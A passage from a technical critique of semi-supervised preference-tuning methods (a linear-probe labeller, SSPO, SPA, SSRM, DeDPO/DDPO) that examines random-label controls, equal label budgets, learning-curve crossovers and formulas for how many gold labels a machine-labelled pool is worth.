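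This is lowest at $\Delta = 0$, and the pull back towards zero gets stronger as the model moves away. Random labels therefore keep the model close to its SFT checkpoint, while labels that follow a pattern move it towards a fixed margin of $1/(2\tau)$, which is 5 at Galatolo and Beloucif's setting of $\tau = 0.1$. If moving that far makes the model's writing worse, the random-label arm will win even though it learns nothing from its labels.

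How large a margin of 5 is depends on whether the code sums the log-ratios over a whole response or averages them per token. If it sums them, the tuned model has to change the relative probability of the two responses by a factor of about 150, which is modest for a long text. If it averages them, the model has to make a change of that size at a typical token, and few models would still write normal sentences afterwards. The paper doesn't specify which the experiments used.

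Several other results fit this explanation. The probe's labels for Nectar can't be harmful in themselves, since DPO training on them beat DPO training on random labels for all five models. On HH-RLHF, two of the five IPO models trained on the probe's labels lost to their own SFT checkpoints, Gemma 3 4B by 46.2 points and Llama 3.2 3B by 20.0. Galatolo and Beloucif saw occasional degenerate text in the IPO comparisons for Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 0.6B. With Qwen, IPO produced such text more often with gold labels than with the probe's. A labelling method can easily beat gold labels if the model trained on them has broken down.

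The best evidence for the paper's own interpretation is Qwen 3 14B on HH-RLHF. The IPO model trained on the probe's labels beat the one trained on gold labels by 70.6 points, the one trained on random labels by 79.0 and the SFT checkpoint by 82.4, so it clearly improved on the checkpoint. But IPO's tolerance for noise is unlikely to explain the 70-point lead over gold labels, because the probe agrees with those labels on about 60% of pairs and noise tolerance could at most bring the two models level. More likely, this one gold-label run went badly.

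Human raters and the AI judge disagreed about Llama 3.2 3B trained with IPO on HH-RLHF. People preferred the probe arm to the gold-label arm by 76.2% to 19.0% and to the random-label arm by 52.6% to 26.3%, while the AI judge favoured the other arm in both comparisons, by net margins of 10.4 and 25.6 points. Galatolo and Beloucif write that people and the AI judge agreed in direction in all six comparisons they checked, but the net win rates in these two have opposite signs. The human samples were small, with perhaps 40 comparisons each, so the probe arm's lead over random labels could be due to chance, but its lead over gold labels is too large for that.

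Comparing the gold-label and random-label arms would help decide between the two explanations. If IPO tolerates noise, gold labels should do much better than random ones. If the training was unstable, gold labels should do worse, and a smaller margin or fewer updates should reduce the damage.

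## Equal label budgets with a large unlabelled pool

A same-pairs comparison with gold labels needs a gold label for every pair in the pool, which someone adapting a model to a new community doesn't have. She may have 500 gold-labelled pairs and tens of thousands of unlabelled ones. She can run DPO directly on the 500 pairs, or fit a labeller to them, label the pool and run DPO on that. An equal-budget comparison shows which option gives the better model, but not whether the difference comes from the labels or from the extra pairs and updates.

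### The results with 500 labels per arm

Galatolo and Beloucif ran this comparison with DPO on HH-RLHF. The figures are in percent or percentage points, and the intervals include only the uncertainty from sampling 500 prompts.

| Model | Probe arm wins | 500-gold arm wins | Ties | Probe's net lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 47.0 | 28.6 | 24.4 | +18.4 | +11 to +26 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38.0 | 37.6 | 24.4 | +0.4 | −7 to +8 |
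| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.2 | 30.2 | 28.5 | +11.0 | +4 to +18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.8 | 30.4 | 35.8 | +3.4 | −4 to +10 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 27.6 | 30.4 | 42.0 | −2.8 | −9 to +4 |

The probe arm did better in four of the five settings, as reported, but only its leads for Qwen 3 14B and Llama 3.2 3B exceed two standard errors. Its lead for Gemma comes from two prompts out of 500. If the two arms were equally good, the probe arm would still lead for at least four of five models about one time in five. Its average lead is 6.1 points, so it probably has a small advantage overall, most of it from two models.

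The paper also puts the largest advantage at 11.2%, "excluding ties", which doesn't match the table. The largest net lead is 18.4 points. With ties excluded, the 14B probe model won 62.2% of comparisons, 12.2 points above an even split. The nearest figure is Llama 3.2 3B's lead of 11.0 points, so the 11.2% may be a mistake.

The choice of dataset and tuning method matters more than the slip. With DPO on HH-RLHF, the probe's labels were barely better than coin flips, with an average lead of 3.4 points over the random-label control. The probe arm therefore beat the arms trained on 500 gold labels and 50,000 random labels by fairly similar margins, which suggests that those two arms performed about equally well. If so, a practitioner with no gold labels could have labelled the pool at random and done about as well as by training on 500 gold labels. Comparing the random-label arm with the 500-gold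 arm would test this without further training. The same equal-budget experiment on Nectar, where the probe's labels contain much more information, would have been a better test of the method.

### Eight updates during the warm-up

The paper gives one set of hyperparameters for all its preference-tuning runs, including a warm-up that raises the learning rate to its full value over the first 100 updates. If the 500-gold arm used these settings, it made only 8 updates and ended early in the warm-up.

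With a linear warm-up, the first update uses 1% of the full learning rate and the eighth uses 8%, so the eight together add up to 0.36 of one full-rate update. The probe arm's 782 updates add up to between 390 and 730 full-rate updates, depending on whether the rate declines after the warm-up. That arm had a hundred times as many pairs but more than a thousand times as much total learning rate. This total matters because AdamW, the optimiser, rescales gradients so that each update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, even if the gradient is small. A model trained this way on 500 pairs could hardly have moved from its SFT checkpoint.

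We can use the published results to check whether the 500-gold model is almost identical to the SFT checkpoint. If it is, the probe arm should do about equally well against both.

| Model | Ties with 500-gold arm | Ties with SFT checkpoint | Net lead over 500-gold arm | Net lead over SFT checkpoint | Net lead over random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 24.4 | 9.8 | +18.4 | +52.0 | +5.0 |
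| Gemma 3 4B | 24.4 | 30.0 | +0.4 | +9.6 | +3.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.5 | 28.2 | +11.0 | +12.6 | +6.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35.8 | 33.4 | +3.4 | +14.2 | +5.4 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 42.0 | 40.6 | −2.8 | +15.0 | −3.4 |

The two tie rates are within 3 points of each other for three models and within 6 for Gemma, as we would expect if the 500-gold models had barely changed. But for every model, the probe's lead over the checkpoint is larger than its lead over the 500-gold arm, by 34 points for Qwen 3 14B and 18 for Qwen 3 0.6B. Taken at face value, this means direct training on 500 pairs clearly improved those two models, which eight warm-up updates are unlikely to do. The 500-gold arm may have used more passes or a shorter warm-up than the paper lists.

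Alternatively, the comparison with the checkpoint may have been run differently, for example with other prompts or another prompt format. The random-label model should also have stayed near the checkpoint, yet the probe's lead over it is also much smaller than its lead over the checkpoint. If two models that should resemble the checkpoint give results similar to each other's but different from the checkpoint's, the checkpoint comparison may be the unreliable one. That would weaken the earlier inference that training on the pool improves the 14B model even with random labels. Comparing the 500-gold arm directly with the checkpoint would help decide between these explanations.

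### Better baselines from the same 500 labels

Direct training needs settings that suit 500 pairs. The simplest change is to shorten the warm-up to, say, a tenth of the run. More passes over the data would also help. Completing a 100-update warm-up takes about 13 passes, and matching the probe arm's 782 updates takes about 100. The learning rate also needs to be tuned separately. Galatolo and Beloucif chose a single rate for all their experiments, and a rate that works well over 782 updates may be too low for a much shorter run.

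Repeated passes risk overfitting, because each one pushes the same 500 margins wider. If about a quarter of HH-RLHF labels contradict the prevailing view, as estimated earlier, then about 125 of the 500 do, and a model trained on them a hundred times may memorise them. Label smoothing limits the margins. Stopping early also helps, but deciding when to stop requires held-out labels.

Validation labels can come out of the same budget, with 400 pairs for training and 100 for validation. An accuracy of 60% on 100 pairs has a standard error of about 5 points, which is precise enough to detect a collapsed run but not to choose between two similar learning rates. Oliver and colleagues similarly concluded that validation sets of a realistic size are too small to compare methods or settings reliably for image classifiers.

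Overfitting may be a minor problem. In most of the text-classification experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the training loss settled within 300 updates, and they found that continuing to 6,000 did not harm accuracy on new text. But a classifier only has to choose a category, whereas a model tuned with DPO must still write fluent answers after training has repeatedly lowered the probability of the same rejected responses. Publishing the baseline's results after 1, 5, 20 and 100 passes would be safest.

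The pool arm can also make better use of the gold labels. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on noisy labels, then continued fine-tuning it on clean ones. This simple procedure performed as well as or better than more elaborate methods that were followed by the same fine-tuning on clean labels. For preference tuning, the equivalent would be DPO on the probe-labelled pool followed by DPO on the 500 gold pairs.

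In their experiments, the second stage worked best when about half of the clean labels contradicted the noisy ones, and much worse when over 70% agreed. A linear probe with thousands of weights can fit almost all of its own 500 training pairs, so it would rarely contradict their labels. Fitting the probe to half of the seed set and saving the other half for the final stage might work better.

Another baseline uses no unlabelled pool. Oliver and colleagues took a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, a large labelled collection of photographs, and fine-tuned it on 4,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10. Its error rate was 12.09%, compared with 13.13% for the best of their semi-supervised methods, which also used 41,000 unlabelled images. Someone with 500 labels from a particular community could similarly start with a model already trained on a large public preference dataset. This uses other people's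 gold labels, but they are free. It may not work for preferences far from the mainstream, since Galatolo and Beloucif found that alignment can erase the distinctions such a community cares about. Their method is meant for this situation, so comparing it with this baseline would be a useful test.

### Extra text in SSPO

Lee and colleagues, the group behind the UltraChat experiment, call their method semi-supervised preference optimization (SSPO). It learns from a few labelled pairs and many single responses. At each update, training proceeds as follows:

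1. The reward for a response is its average log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant. This reward comes from SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.
2. The algorithm estimates how rewards are distributed among the winners and losers in the labelled pairs, and finds the threshold $\hat\delta$ that should separate them with the fewest errors.
3. An unlabelled response with reward $r$ above the threshold counts as a winner, and one below it counts as a loser. If $p$ is the assumed share of winners in the pool, the loss is $-p\log\sigma(r-\hat\delta)$ for a winner and $-(1-p)\log\sigma(\hat\delta-r)$ for a loser.
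4. The algorithm adds this loss to SimPO's loss on the labelled pairs. At first only the labelled pairs count, and the pool gains weight as training continues.

A pseudo-label in SSPO therefore depends on the probability the model assigns to the response. The starting models had already learned from UltraChat during SFT, so they may have assigned fairly high probabilities to most of its responses. If nearly all of the responses score above the threshold, SSPO comes close to ordinary fine-tuning on UltraChat.

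In the main experiment, SSPO trained on 611 or 6,113 labelled pairs from UltraFeedback and on the UltraChat responses, while baselines such as DPO and SimPO trained only on the labelled pairs. To measure what the pseudo-labels contribute, we need a control that trains on the same UltraChat text without pseudo-labels. In the appendix, Lee and colleagues report two such controls, which combine DPO or SimPO on the labelled pairs with ordinary fine-tuning on the UltraChat responses, treating every response as a good example. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent, for Mistral 7B.

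| Method | Extra text | 611 labelled pairs | 6,113 labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | 17.0 | 18.0 |
| SimPO | none | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| SimPO + fine-tuning | UltraChat | 25.1 | 27.3 |
| DPO + fine-tuning | UltraChat | 26.5 | 29.5 |
| SSPO | UltraChat | 26.7 | 30.0 |

With 611 pairs, SSPO beats DPO by 9.7 points, and fine-tuning on the same text accounts for 9.5 of them. With 6,113 pairs, SSPO's lead is 12.0 points, and fine-tuning accounts for 11.5. The remaining differences of 0.2 and 0.5 points are much too small to distinguish from sampling error on a benchmark of 805 questions.

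SimPO is the closer match because SSPO uses SimPO's reward and applies SimPO's loss to the labelled pairs. In that comparison, the pseudo-labels add 1.6 points with 611 pairs (roughly an eighth of the total gain) and 2.7 points with 6,113 pairs (roughly a quarter). Lee and colleagues conclude that SSPO's advantage is "not merely a result of data scale". The figures are consistent with a modest effect beyond data scale, but most of the gain came from training on UltraChat.

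The same controls also change how to interpret the method's apparent robustness to the assumed share of winners. Using 6,113 labelled pairs, Lee and colleagues tested five values for this share and obtained scores of 25.6% for 0.1, 29.0% for 0.3, 30.0% for 0.5, 28.8% for 0.7 and 25.7% for 0.9. They describe the method as robust because all five scores are far above the 19.1% of the best baseline in the main experiment. But only the score for 0.5 is higher than the 29.5% from DPO with fine-tuning. Since the method works under almost any assumption about the pool, its gains probably owe little to labelling the pool correctly.

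One of the SSPO paper's toy experiments contains something close to a random-label control. The task was to prefer the shortest of ten random words to the longest, but half of the labels were reversed, so the labelled pairs gave no net information about the preference. With ten such pairs and 1,000 unlabelled samples, SSPO chose correctly 75.7% of the time, compared with 57.1% for DPO. The labels can't have taught the model which word to prefer, so although the paper counts this result as robustness to noise, the information must have come from elsewhere, such as the unlabelled samples or the model's existing tendency to assign short words higher probability.

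The controls don't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the extra updates. With 611 pairs, DPO ran for about 10 updates, while SSPO ran for roughly 670 at 20 times the learning rate. Running DPO on the 611 pairs for 670 updates would help separate the two effects, although it would use each pair about 70 times.

The size of the gain also depends on the model and the benchmark. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of ten, Mistral scored 7.7 with SSPO and 7.6 with DPO. With Llama 3 8B and 611 pairs, SSPO's win rate on AlpacaEval was about 15%, no better than the best baseline's 14.9%.

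### What SPA and SSRM treat as free

The 14.9% baseline was semi-supervised reward modelling (SSRM), which He and colleagues proposed in 2024. Lee and colleagues also tested Kim and colleagues' 2025 method, spread preference annotation (SPA), which was the strongest of the main baselines for Mistral. All the methods in this group can use the same number of gold labels, but they differ in what else they need.

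| Method | Unlabelled material | Responses generated for training | Source of the pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | response pairs | none | classifier on activations |
| SSPO | single responses | none | reward threshold |
| SPA | prompts | several per prompt, in each round | reward implied by DPO |
| SSRM | response pairs | one more per prompt in this experiment | reward model, if at least 80% confident |

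In each round of SPA, the model answers new prompts several times, labels its own answers using the reward implied by DPO, and trains on them. SSRM also works in rounds, each of which labels pairs, keeps only the labels above a confidence threshold, and retrains a reward model. Lee and colleagues ran two rounds of SPA with Mistral and three rounds of SSRM.

With 611 gold labels, SPA scored 18.2% and SSPO 26.7%. Their budgets are equal if we count only gold labels, but SPA learns from answers that its own model writes, whereas SSPO gets thousands of answers that ChatGPT wrote for UltraChat. Even with all 61,135 labelled pairs, SPA scored only 26.2%, slightly less than DPO with fine-tuning scored with 611 pairs. On this benchmark, having good answers to imitate seems to have helped more than having a hundred times as many labels, although a better-tuned version of SPA might have narrowed the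 gap.

Some of these resources are harder for practitioners to get than others. A small language community, for example, may easily collect prompts but have no existing answers in its language, and two answers to the same prompt would be even harder to find. Researchers should therefore report the number of prompts, outside responses and generated responses in each arm, as well as the number of gold labels.

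### Gold labels used to choose settings

The running example's budget of 500 labels excludes the held-out examples used to choose the learning rate. Lee and colleagues did include validation data in their counts of 611 and 6,113 pairs.

Validating on pseudo-labels doesn't always avoid the problem. When Zhu and colleagues chose settings that way, their classifiers were no better than ones with randomly chosen settings. A small clean validation set was enough to make the specialised methods work, and the benefit usually levelled off at about 30 examples per class.

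The clean examples were often more useful as training data than as validation data. Training directly on 10 clean examples per class beat one of the best noisy-label methods on most of the sentence-classification tasks, even though that method used the same examples for validation. Finding names in text was harder. On one dataset, direct training needed 400 clean sentences to do better, which was still only 0.3% of the number in the noisy set.

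An evaluation set can also become a hidden validation set. In *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024) labelled response pairs using simple rules, such as preferring the longer response or the one with fewer offensive words. They used a statistical model to combine the rules' outputs into one label per pair, with a confidence score. They then trained reward models on a small gold-labelled set plus the pairs with the highest confidence scores, and compared them with models trained on the gold labels alone.

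On HH-RLHF, the rules matched the hidden labels on only 53% of pairs. Adding 1,051 rule-labelled pairs to 1,448 gold-labelled ones raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 53.1% to 54.1%. However, Hauptvogel and colleagues tried many confidence thresholds and picked the best result on the evaluation set. The highest of several noisy scores tends to beat a single baseline score even if the extra pairs are useless. They also seem to have developed the rules on 10% of the dataset, so the arms with a stated budget of 1% or 2% may have benefited from additional gold labels.

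On HH-RLHF, the added pairs did not improve results when 5% or 10% of the dataset had gold labels. On UltraFeedback, adding about 1,900 confident pairs to 2,419 gold ones raised the score by about 2 points, while adding 21,242 lowered it by about 2. A larger pool therefore does not always help, at least for a reward model and a weak labeller.

### Pools with hidden labels

In most of these experiments, researchers create the unlabelled pool by hiding most of the labels in a fully labelled dataset. This lets them measure the labeller's accuracy and train a gold-label arm, but it makes the task easier than in practice.

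If researchers choose the seed set at random from the pool, it has the same mix of prompts, responses and annotators as the pool. According to *Weakly Supervised Learning Creates a Fusion of Modeling Cultures* (2021), most semi-supervised algorithms assume that labels are missing completely at random, and can do worse than training directly on the labelled examples when this is false. In real projects, this assumption is often false. For example, the first 500 labels may come from whichever volunteers were available and cover the topics they found interesting, while the pool comes from a website with different users.

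Oliver and colleagues give the example of a developer building a classifier for ten people's faces. She has only a few photographs of each person, so she adds a large collection of unlabelled faces, almost none of which belong to those ten people. In their experiments with image classifiers, semi-supervised methods could get much worse when the labelled and unlabelled images contained different classes. A preference pool can contain topics and kinds of disagreement that are absent from the seed set, but it can't have the wrong classes, because one response in every pair can be the winner.

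Hiding a label doesn't always remove its influence on the pool. In one popular version of UltraFeedback, which Hauptvogel and colleagues used, each pair consists of the response GPT-4 rated highest and one of the other three responses to the prompt, chosen at random. Without the ratings, we could only pick two of the four responses at random, and half of those pairs would not include the top-rated one. Random pairs would probably be closer in quality on average and harder to label. The statistical model that combined the simple rules agreed with the hidden labels on 64% of the selected pairs, compared with 57% in another version of the dataset, although the two versions also differ in how the overall ratings were computed.

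Hauptvogel and colleagues also tested a pool that had never had labels. Their seed set came from MT-Bench and contained fewer than 1,000 human judgements of answers by six models, including GPT-4. For the pool, they collected prompts from several other datasets and had two 7-billion-parameter models answer each one, which gave about 24,200 new pairs. When they added 16,522 of these pairs, the reward model's score rose from 71.2% to 78.2%, the largest gain in the paper.

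This is encouraging, since the pool differed from the seed set in both prompts and models. But the evaluation set had only 386 judgements, and MT-Bench has 80 questions, so the same questions almost certainly appeared in training and evaluation. The preference was also unusually simple. Choosing the longer answer matched the human judgement about 70% of the time, and the new pairs may mainly have taught the reward model to favour longer answers.

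Galatolo and Beloucif made a more realistic pool from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries. They fitted a probe to 500 labelled samples from people aged 18 to 24 in Africa, then used it to label the whole dataset of about 27,000 pairs, most of which came from other groups. The baseline was trained directly on all the labelled samples from the target group. They measured how closely each model's answers resembled the responses in that group's data.

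They report that the probe arm was closer in seven of eight settings, but their table shows six. It was ahead with IPO, CPO and KTO for both models, and slightly behind with DPO for both. The pool came mostly from people outside the target group, as it would in practice. But the probe arm still trained on far more PRISM text and for more updates, and any resemblance to PRISM responses improves an arm's score. A random-label arm on the same 27,000 pairs would show whether the group's preferences contributed to the improvement.

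Researchers who collect a new pool can also ask people from the target group to label a few hundred randomly chosen pairs from it, and use those labels only for evaluation. They could then measure the labeller's accuracy on the pairs the model will train on, which may be lower than its accuracy on held-out seed pairs.

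## How many gold labels a machine-labelled pool is worth

Someone deciding whether to pay for more annotation needs to know how many gold labels the cheap machine labels can replace. We can estimate this by training models on increasing numbers of gold labels until one performs as well as the model trained on the machine-labelled pool. The number needed is the pool's gold-label equivalent.

### Reading the number off a learning curve

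A learning curve plots performance against the number of training examples. In *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, Le Scao and Rush (2021) used pairs of these curves to answer a similar question about text classifiers. They fine-tuned the same language model in two ways. The first added a generic output layer, called a head. The second turned each example into a fill-in-the-blank question, called a prompt, which the model answered with a word such as "yes" or "no". They trained both versions on 10 examples, then 15, 20 and so on up to the full dataset, with four runs at each size.

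The advantage of a prompt depends on the accuracy at which we compare the curves, so they averaged it. Let $n_{\text{head}}(q)$ and $n_{\text{prompt}}(q)$ be the numbers of examples that the two versions need to reach accuracy $q$. Over the range from $q_0$ to $q_1$ that both curves cover, the average advantage is

$$\frac{1}{q_1 - q_0}\int_{q_0}^{q_1} \big[n_{\text{head}}(q) - n_{\text{prompt}}(q)\big]\,dq$$

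A prompt's worth in examples is the area between the curves divided by the height of that area. On MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, a prompt was worth 3,506 examples, with a standard deviation of 536 across subsets of the runs. On COPA, a small commonsense task, it was worth 288 examples with a standard deviation of 242, so the estimate was very uncertain even with four runs per point.

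They also trained a control in which random first names replaced answer words such as "yes" and "no". On MNLI this version was still worth 3,355 examples more than the head, so the meaning of the answer words contributed very little. A random-label control could serve the same purpose in preference tuning. If a pool were worth 800 gold labels with coin-flip labels and 1,200 with probe labels, the probe's labels would account for only 400 of the 1,200.

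### The crossover on HH-RLHF

Galatolo and Beloucif measured part of such a curve with DPO on HH-RLHF by comparing the probe arm with baselines trained on 500 to 5,000 gold labels. The table gives the probe arm's net win rate in percentage points, converted from their win-tie rates, and includes the 50,000-label baseline from their main experiment. The last column estimates the number of gold labels at which the two arms tie, by linear interpolation between the budgets where the probe arm goes from leading to trailing.

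| Model | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 50,000 | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | +18.4 | +6.0 | −21.0 | −21.2 | −34.0 | 1,330 |
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.4 | −6.4 | −26.4 | −39.4 | −43.0 | 530 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +11.0 | +6.0 | −17.6 | −35.6 | −27.0 | 1,380 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +3.4 | +6.0 | −13.0 | −32.0 | −36.8 | 1,470 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | −2.8 | +2.2 | −32.2 | −46.8 | −46.0 | 1,100 |
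| Average | +6.1 | +2.8 | −22.0 | −35.0 | −37.4 | 1,170 |

The paper reports that the crossover lies consistently between 1,000 and 2,500 gold labels, but this is true of only four of the five models. Gemma's lies between 500 and 1,000. The upper limit is well supported because every model's probe arm did worse than the 2,500-label baseline by more than three standard errors. The lower limit is much less certain because all five differences at 1,000 labels are within two standard errors of zero.

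On average, the probe's 50,000 labels were worth about 1,200 gold labels. The probe itself needed 500 gold labels, so it saved about 700.

The true saving may be smaller. Under the published settings, 5,000 pairs give only about 78 updates, so baselines trained on that many pairs or fewer would have stopped during the learning-rate warm-up. Better-trained baselines would probably have overtaken the probe with fewer pairs.

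Galatolo and Beloucif instead call the crossover a conservative lower bound, because DPO tolerates label noise worst of their four tuning methods. On this dataset, the probe arm did lose to 50,000 gold labels by less with CPO and KTO than with DPO. They also expect higher crossovers on other datasets, but the Nectar results offer little support for this. With DPO, the probe arm lost to the gold-label arm by an average of 49 points on Nectar, compared with 37 on HH-RLHF.

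### Ten times the labels on a flat curve

Increasing the baseline from 5,000 to 50,000 gold labels barely changed the average result. For two models, the probe arm did slightly better against the larger baseline. When extra labels make so little difference, matching the 50,000-label baseline is hardly more impressive than matching the 5,000-label one.

SSPO learns from a few labelled pairs and many single responses. Lee and colleagues, who developed it, emphasise that SSPO with 1% of UltraFeedback beats strong baselines trained on 10%. With Mistral 7B, however, the DPO baseline trained on 10% was about as easy to beat as the one trained on 1%. Ten times as many labels raised DPO's AlpacaEval score only from 17.0% to 18.0%, a difference within sampling error, while SSPO scored 26.7% with the smaller set.

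We can't sensibly convert SSPO's lead into gold labels either, because DPO's score barely rises with more labels. If DPO gained one point from every tenfold increase in labels, it would need about three trillion labelled pairs to reach 26.7%. DPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the same extra text also beat baselines with ten times as many labels, without using any pseudo-labels.

Before claiming that a method saves labels, researchers should show that the baseline clearly improves with more labels over the range in question. If it doesn't, they can report the difference in score but not a number of labels saved.

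### What random errors cost

We can also predict a pool's value from the accuracy of its labels. Let $z$ be the gold label, either $+1$ or $-1$, and suppose for now that gold labels are perfect. Each pseudo-label matches $z$ with probability $a$, and the errors are random. Training has to detect how preferences depend on some feature of the responses, such as politeness. Let $\mu$ be the average strength of that relationship in the gold labels.

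1. As in the same-pairs comparison, the average pseudo-label is $(2a-1)z$, so the relationship shrinks from $\mu$ to $(2a-1)\mu$.
2. Each label is still $+1$ or $-1$. If the relationship is weak, the standard error of an average over $N$ labels is about $1/\sqrt{N}$ for either kind.
3. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore $(2a-1)\mu\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ pseudo-labels and $\mu\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ gold labels.
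4. Setting the two equal gives the gold-label equivalent:

$$n_{\text{eq}} = (2a-1)^2 N$$

At 60% accuracy, 50,000 machine labels are worth $0.2^2 \times 50{,}000 = 2{,}000$ gold labels. At 75%, they are worth 12,500. These figures suit close pairs best. If gold labels are highly predictable from the responses' features, each random error reduces the pool's worth by more than the formula implies.

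At 50% accuracy, labels are worth nothing, however many there are. Lee and colleagues happened to test this in their toy experiment on word length. Going from 10 to 100 pairs raised DPO's accuracy from 74.3% to 84.6% when the labels were correct, but when half of them were reversed, accuracy went from 57.1% to 55.4%.

For the probe on HH-RLHF, the formula gives about 1,200 gold labels with Qwen 3 0.6B (the measured crossover is 1,100), 1,300 with Gemma 3 4B (measured 530) and 2,600 with Llama 3.2 3B (measured 1,380). The agreement is reasonable for such a simple formula, but it treats HH-RLHF's gold labels as perfect, and they are not.

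To correct for this, let $g$ be the probability that a gold label matches the prevailing view among annotators. Two annotators agree if both match it or both depart from it. If their errors are independent, the agreement rate is $c = g^2 + (1-g)^2$, which rearranges to

$$2c - 1 = (2g-1)^2$$

With 63% agreement on HH-RLHF, $2g-1 = \sqrt{0.26} = 0.51$ and $g$ is about 75.5%. Now let $a$ be the probe's accuracy against the prevailing view and $m$ its measured accuracy against the noisy gold labels. If the errors are again independent, then $2m-1 = (2a-1)(2g-1)$. A measured accuracy of 60% implies $2a-1 = 0.20/0.51 = 0.39$, or a true accuracy of about 70%. Since the gold labels are also imperfect, we compare the two signals:

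$$n_{\text{eq}} = N\left(\frac{2a-1}{2g-1}\right)^2 = N\left(\frac{2m-1}{2c-1}\right)^2 = 50{,}000 \times \left(\frac{0.20}{0.26}\right)^2 \approx 29{,}600$$

The same measured accuracy now gives an estimate 15 times as large, which can't be right for this experiment. The baselines with 5,000 and 50,000 gold labels performed about equally well, so a pool worth 29,600 gold labels should have done about as well, but the probe arm lost by 35 to 37 points.

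The discrepancy probably comes from assuming that the pseudo-labels' errors are independent. All 50,000 pseudo-labels come from one set of weights fitted to 500 pairs. If a chance pattern in those pairs gives too much weight to cheerful openings, the probe repeats that mistake wherever a cheerful opening appears in the pool. The uncorrected estimate of 2,000 is closer to the measured value, probably because it makes two mistakes that offset each other. Ignoring noise in the gold labels makes the pool look worse, while ignoring shared errors in the pseudo-labels makes it look better.

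Under the same assumptions, a labeller who always chose the prevailing view would match a single noisy gold label 75.5% of the time, so the probe's 60% accuracy is about 15 points short. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that the probe is close to the human ceiling because they compare it with the 63% agreement between two annotators, which includes the errors of both.

### Errors that do not average out

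Errors shared across the pool put a limit on its value. Suppose that an estimate from $n$ gold labels has a squared error of $1/n$, in suitable units. Let $n_r$ be the value of the pool if all its errors were random, and let $b$ be the systematic error that its labels share. Then

$$n_{\text{eq}} = \frac{1}{b^2 + 1/n_r}$$

Labelling more pairs increases $n_r$ but leaves $b$ unchanged, so the pool can never be worth more than $1/b^2$ gold labels. If $n_r$ is 29,600 and the pool is worth 1,200 gold labels, systematic error accounts for 96% of the total squared error. Labelling ten times as many pairs would raise the pool's value only to about 1,250, and raising it much further would require a better labeller.

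Pham and colleagues found such a limit with image generators. They combined about 1,200 human-labelled pairs with machine-labelled pools of different sizes and used them to tune SD1.5 with ordinary DPO. The model's PickScore was 21.82 with 8,000 machine-labelled pairs, 21.70 with 38,000 and 21.69 with 98,000. Human labels alone gave 21.76 with 1,250 pairs and 21.88 with 5,000. By interpolation, the pool of 8,000 was worth nearly 1,900 extra human labels, while the two larger pools gave lower scores than 1,250 human-labelled pairs alone. The differences are small, so the decline is more credible than the exact values.

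More human labels did not always help either. When the dataset grew from 5,000 to 100,000 pairs, with a quarter human-labelled throughout, ordinary DPO's score went from 21.71 to 21.70. The paper suggests that the larger dataset included noisier human preferences, because the original 5,000 pairs came from a carefully filtered subset. A gold-label equivalent therefore applies only to gold labels of the quality used to draw the curve.

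Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, measured the effect of noisy labels on language models directly. They randomly reversed 40% of the labels in a dataset, then restored the correct labels on a random fifth of the pairs, which left about two-thirds of all labels correct. In a second version, the noisy labels came from a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, instead of random reversals, and the larger Qwen3-30B supplied the gold labels. The two models agreed on 62.4% of pairs. The table shows win rates in percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model at a low sampling temperature, where its word choices are nearly deterministic.

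| Task and source of errors | SFT checkpoint | Mixed labels | Mixed labels, debiased | All gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, random reversals | 47.8 | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Dialogue, random reversals | 44.0 | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| Dialogue, small AI annotator | 48.3 | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 |

Random reversals removed about half of the improvement over the SFT checkpoint. The AI annotator's errors removed about a third, although its labels were hardly more accurate than the randomly reversed ones. Tao and Li had found the same pattern with OPT-125M, whose errors fell mostly on close pairs. The last row is not directly comparable with the others, because it used different response pairs and Qwen3-30B also judged the final answers. Errors that depend on a feature such as length are still likely to limit the value of a large pool.

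### Correcting the pool with gold labels

If some pairs have both a gold label and a pseudo-label, we can measure how far the pseudo-labels distort the loss and subtract the distortion. Pham and colleagues do this in DeDPO, and Xia and colleagues in debiased direct preference optimization (DDPO). Let $\ell_i(z)$ be the DPO loss on pair $i$ with label $z$, and let $\hat z_i$ be its pseudo-label. With $N$ pool pairs and $n$ gold-labelled pairs, the corrected loss is

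$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{pool}} \ell_i(\hat z_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{gold}} \big[\ell_i(z_i) - \ell_i(\hat z_i)\big]$$

The first average is the loss computed as if the pseudo-labels were correct. The second is the average change in loss on the gold-labelled pairs when gold labels replace the pseudo-labels. If both sets of pairs are random samples from the same source, the two pseudo-label terms cancel on average and leave the ordinary DPO loss with gold labels, whatever errors the labeller makes. DeDPO differs slightly in taking the first average over all the pairs, including the gold-labelled ones. If the gold-labelled responses came from a different model than the pool's, Xia and colleagues reweight them to match.

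The labeller must not have trained on the gold pairs used for the correction. Otherwise, it would make almost no errors on them and the correction would be close to zero, so someone with 500 gold labels would have to divide them between training the probe and correcting it.

The correction also adds noise of its own. The difference $z - \hat z$ is zero when the two labels agree and $\pm 2$ when they don't, so its variance is about $4(1-a)$, with $a$ now measured against the gold labels. Using the same approximations as before, the corrected estimate is worth

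$$n_{\text{eq}} = \frac{1}{4(1-a)/n + 1/N}$$

gold labels. The table applies this to 500 gold labels for the correction and a pool of 50,000 pairs. For comparison, the middle column gives the value of the pool if all its errors are random.

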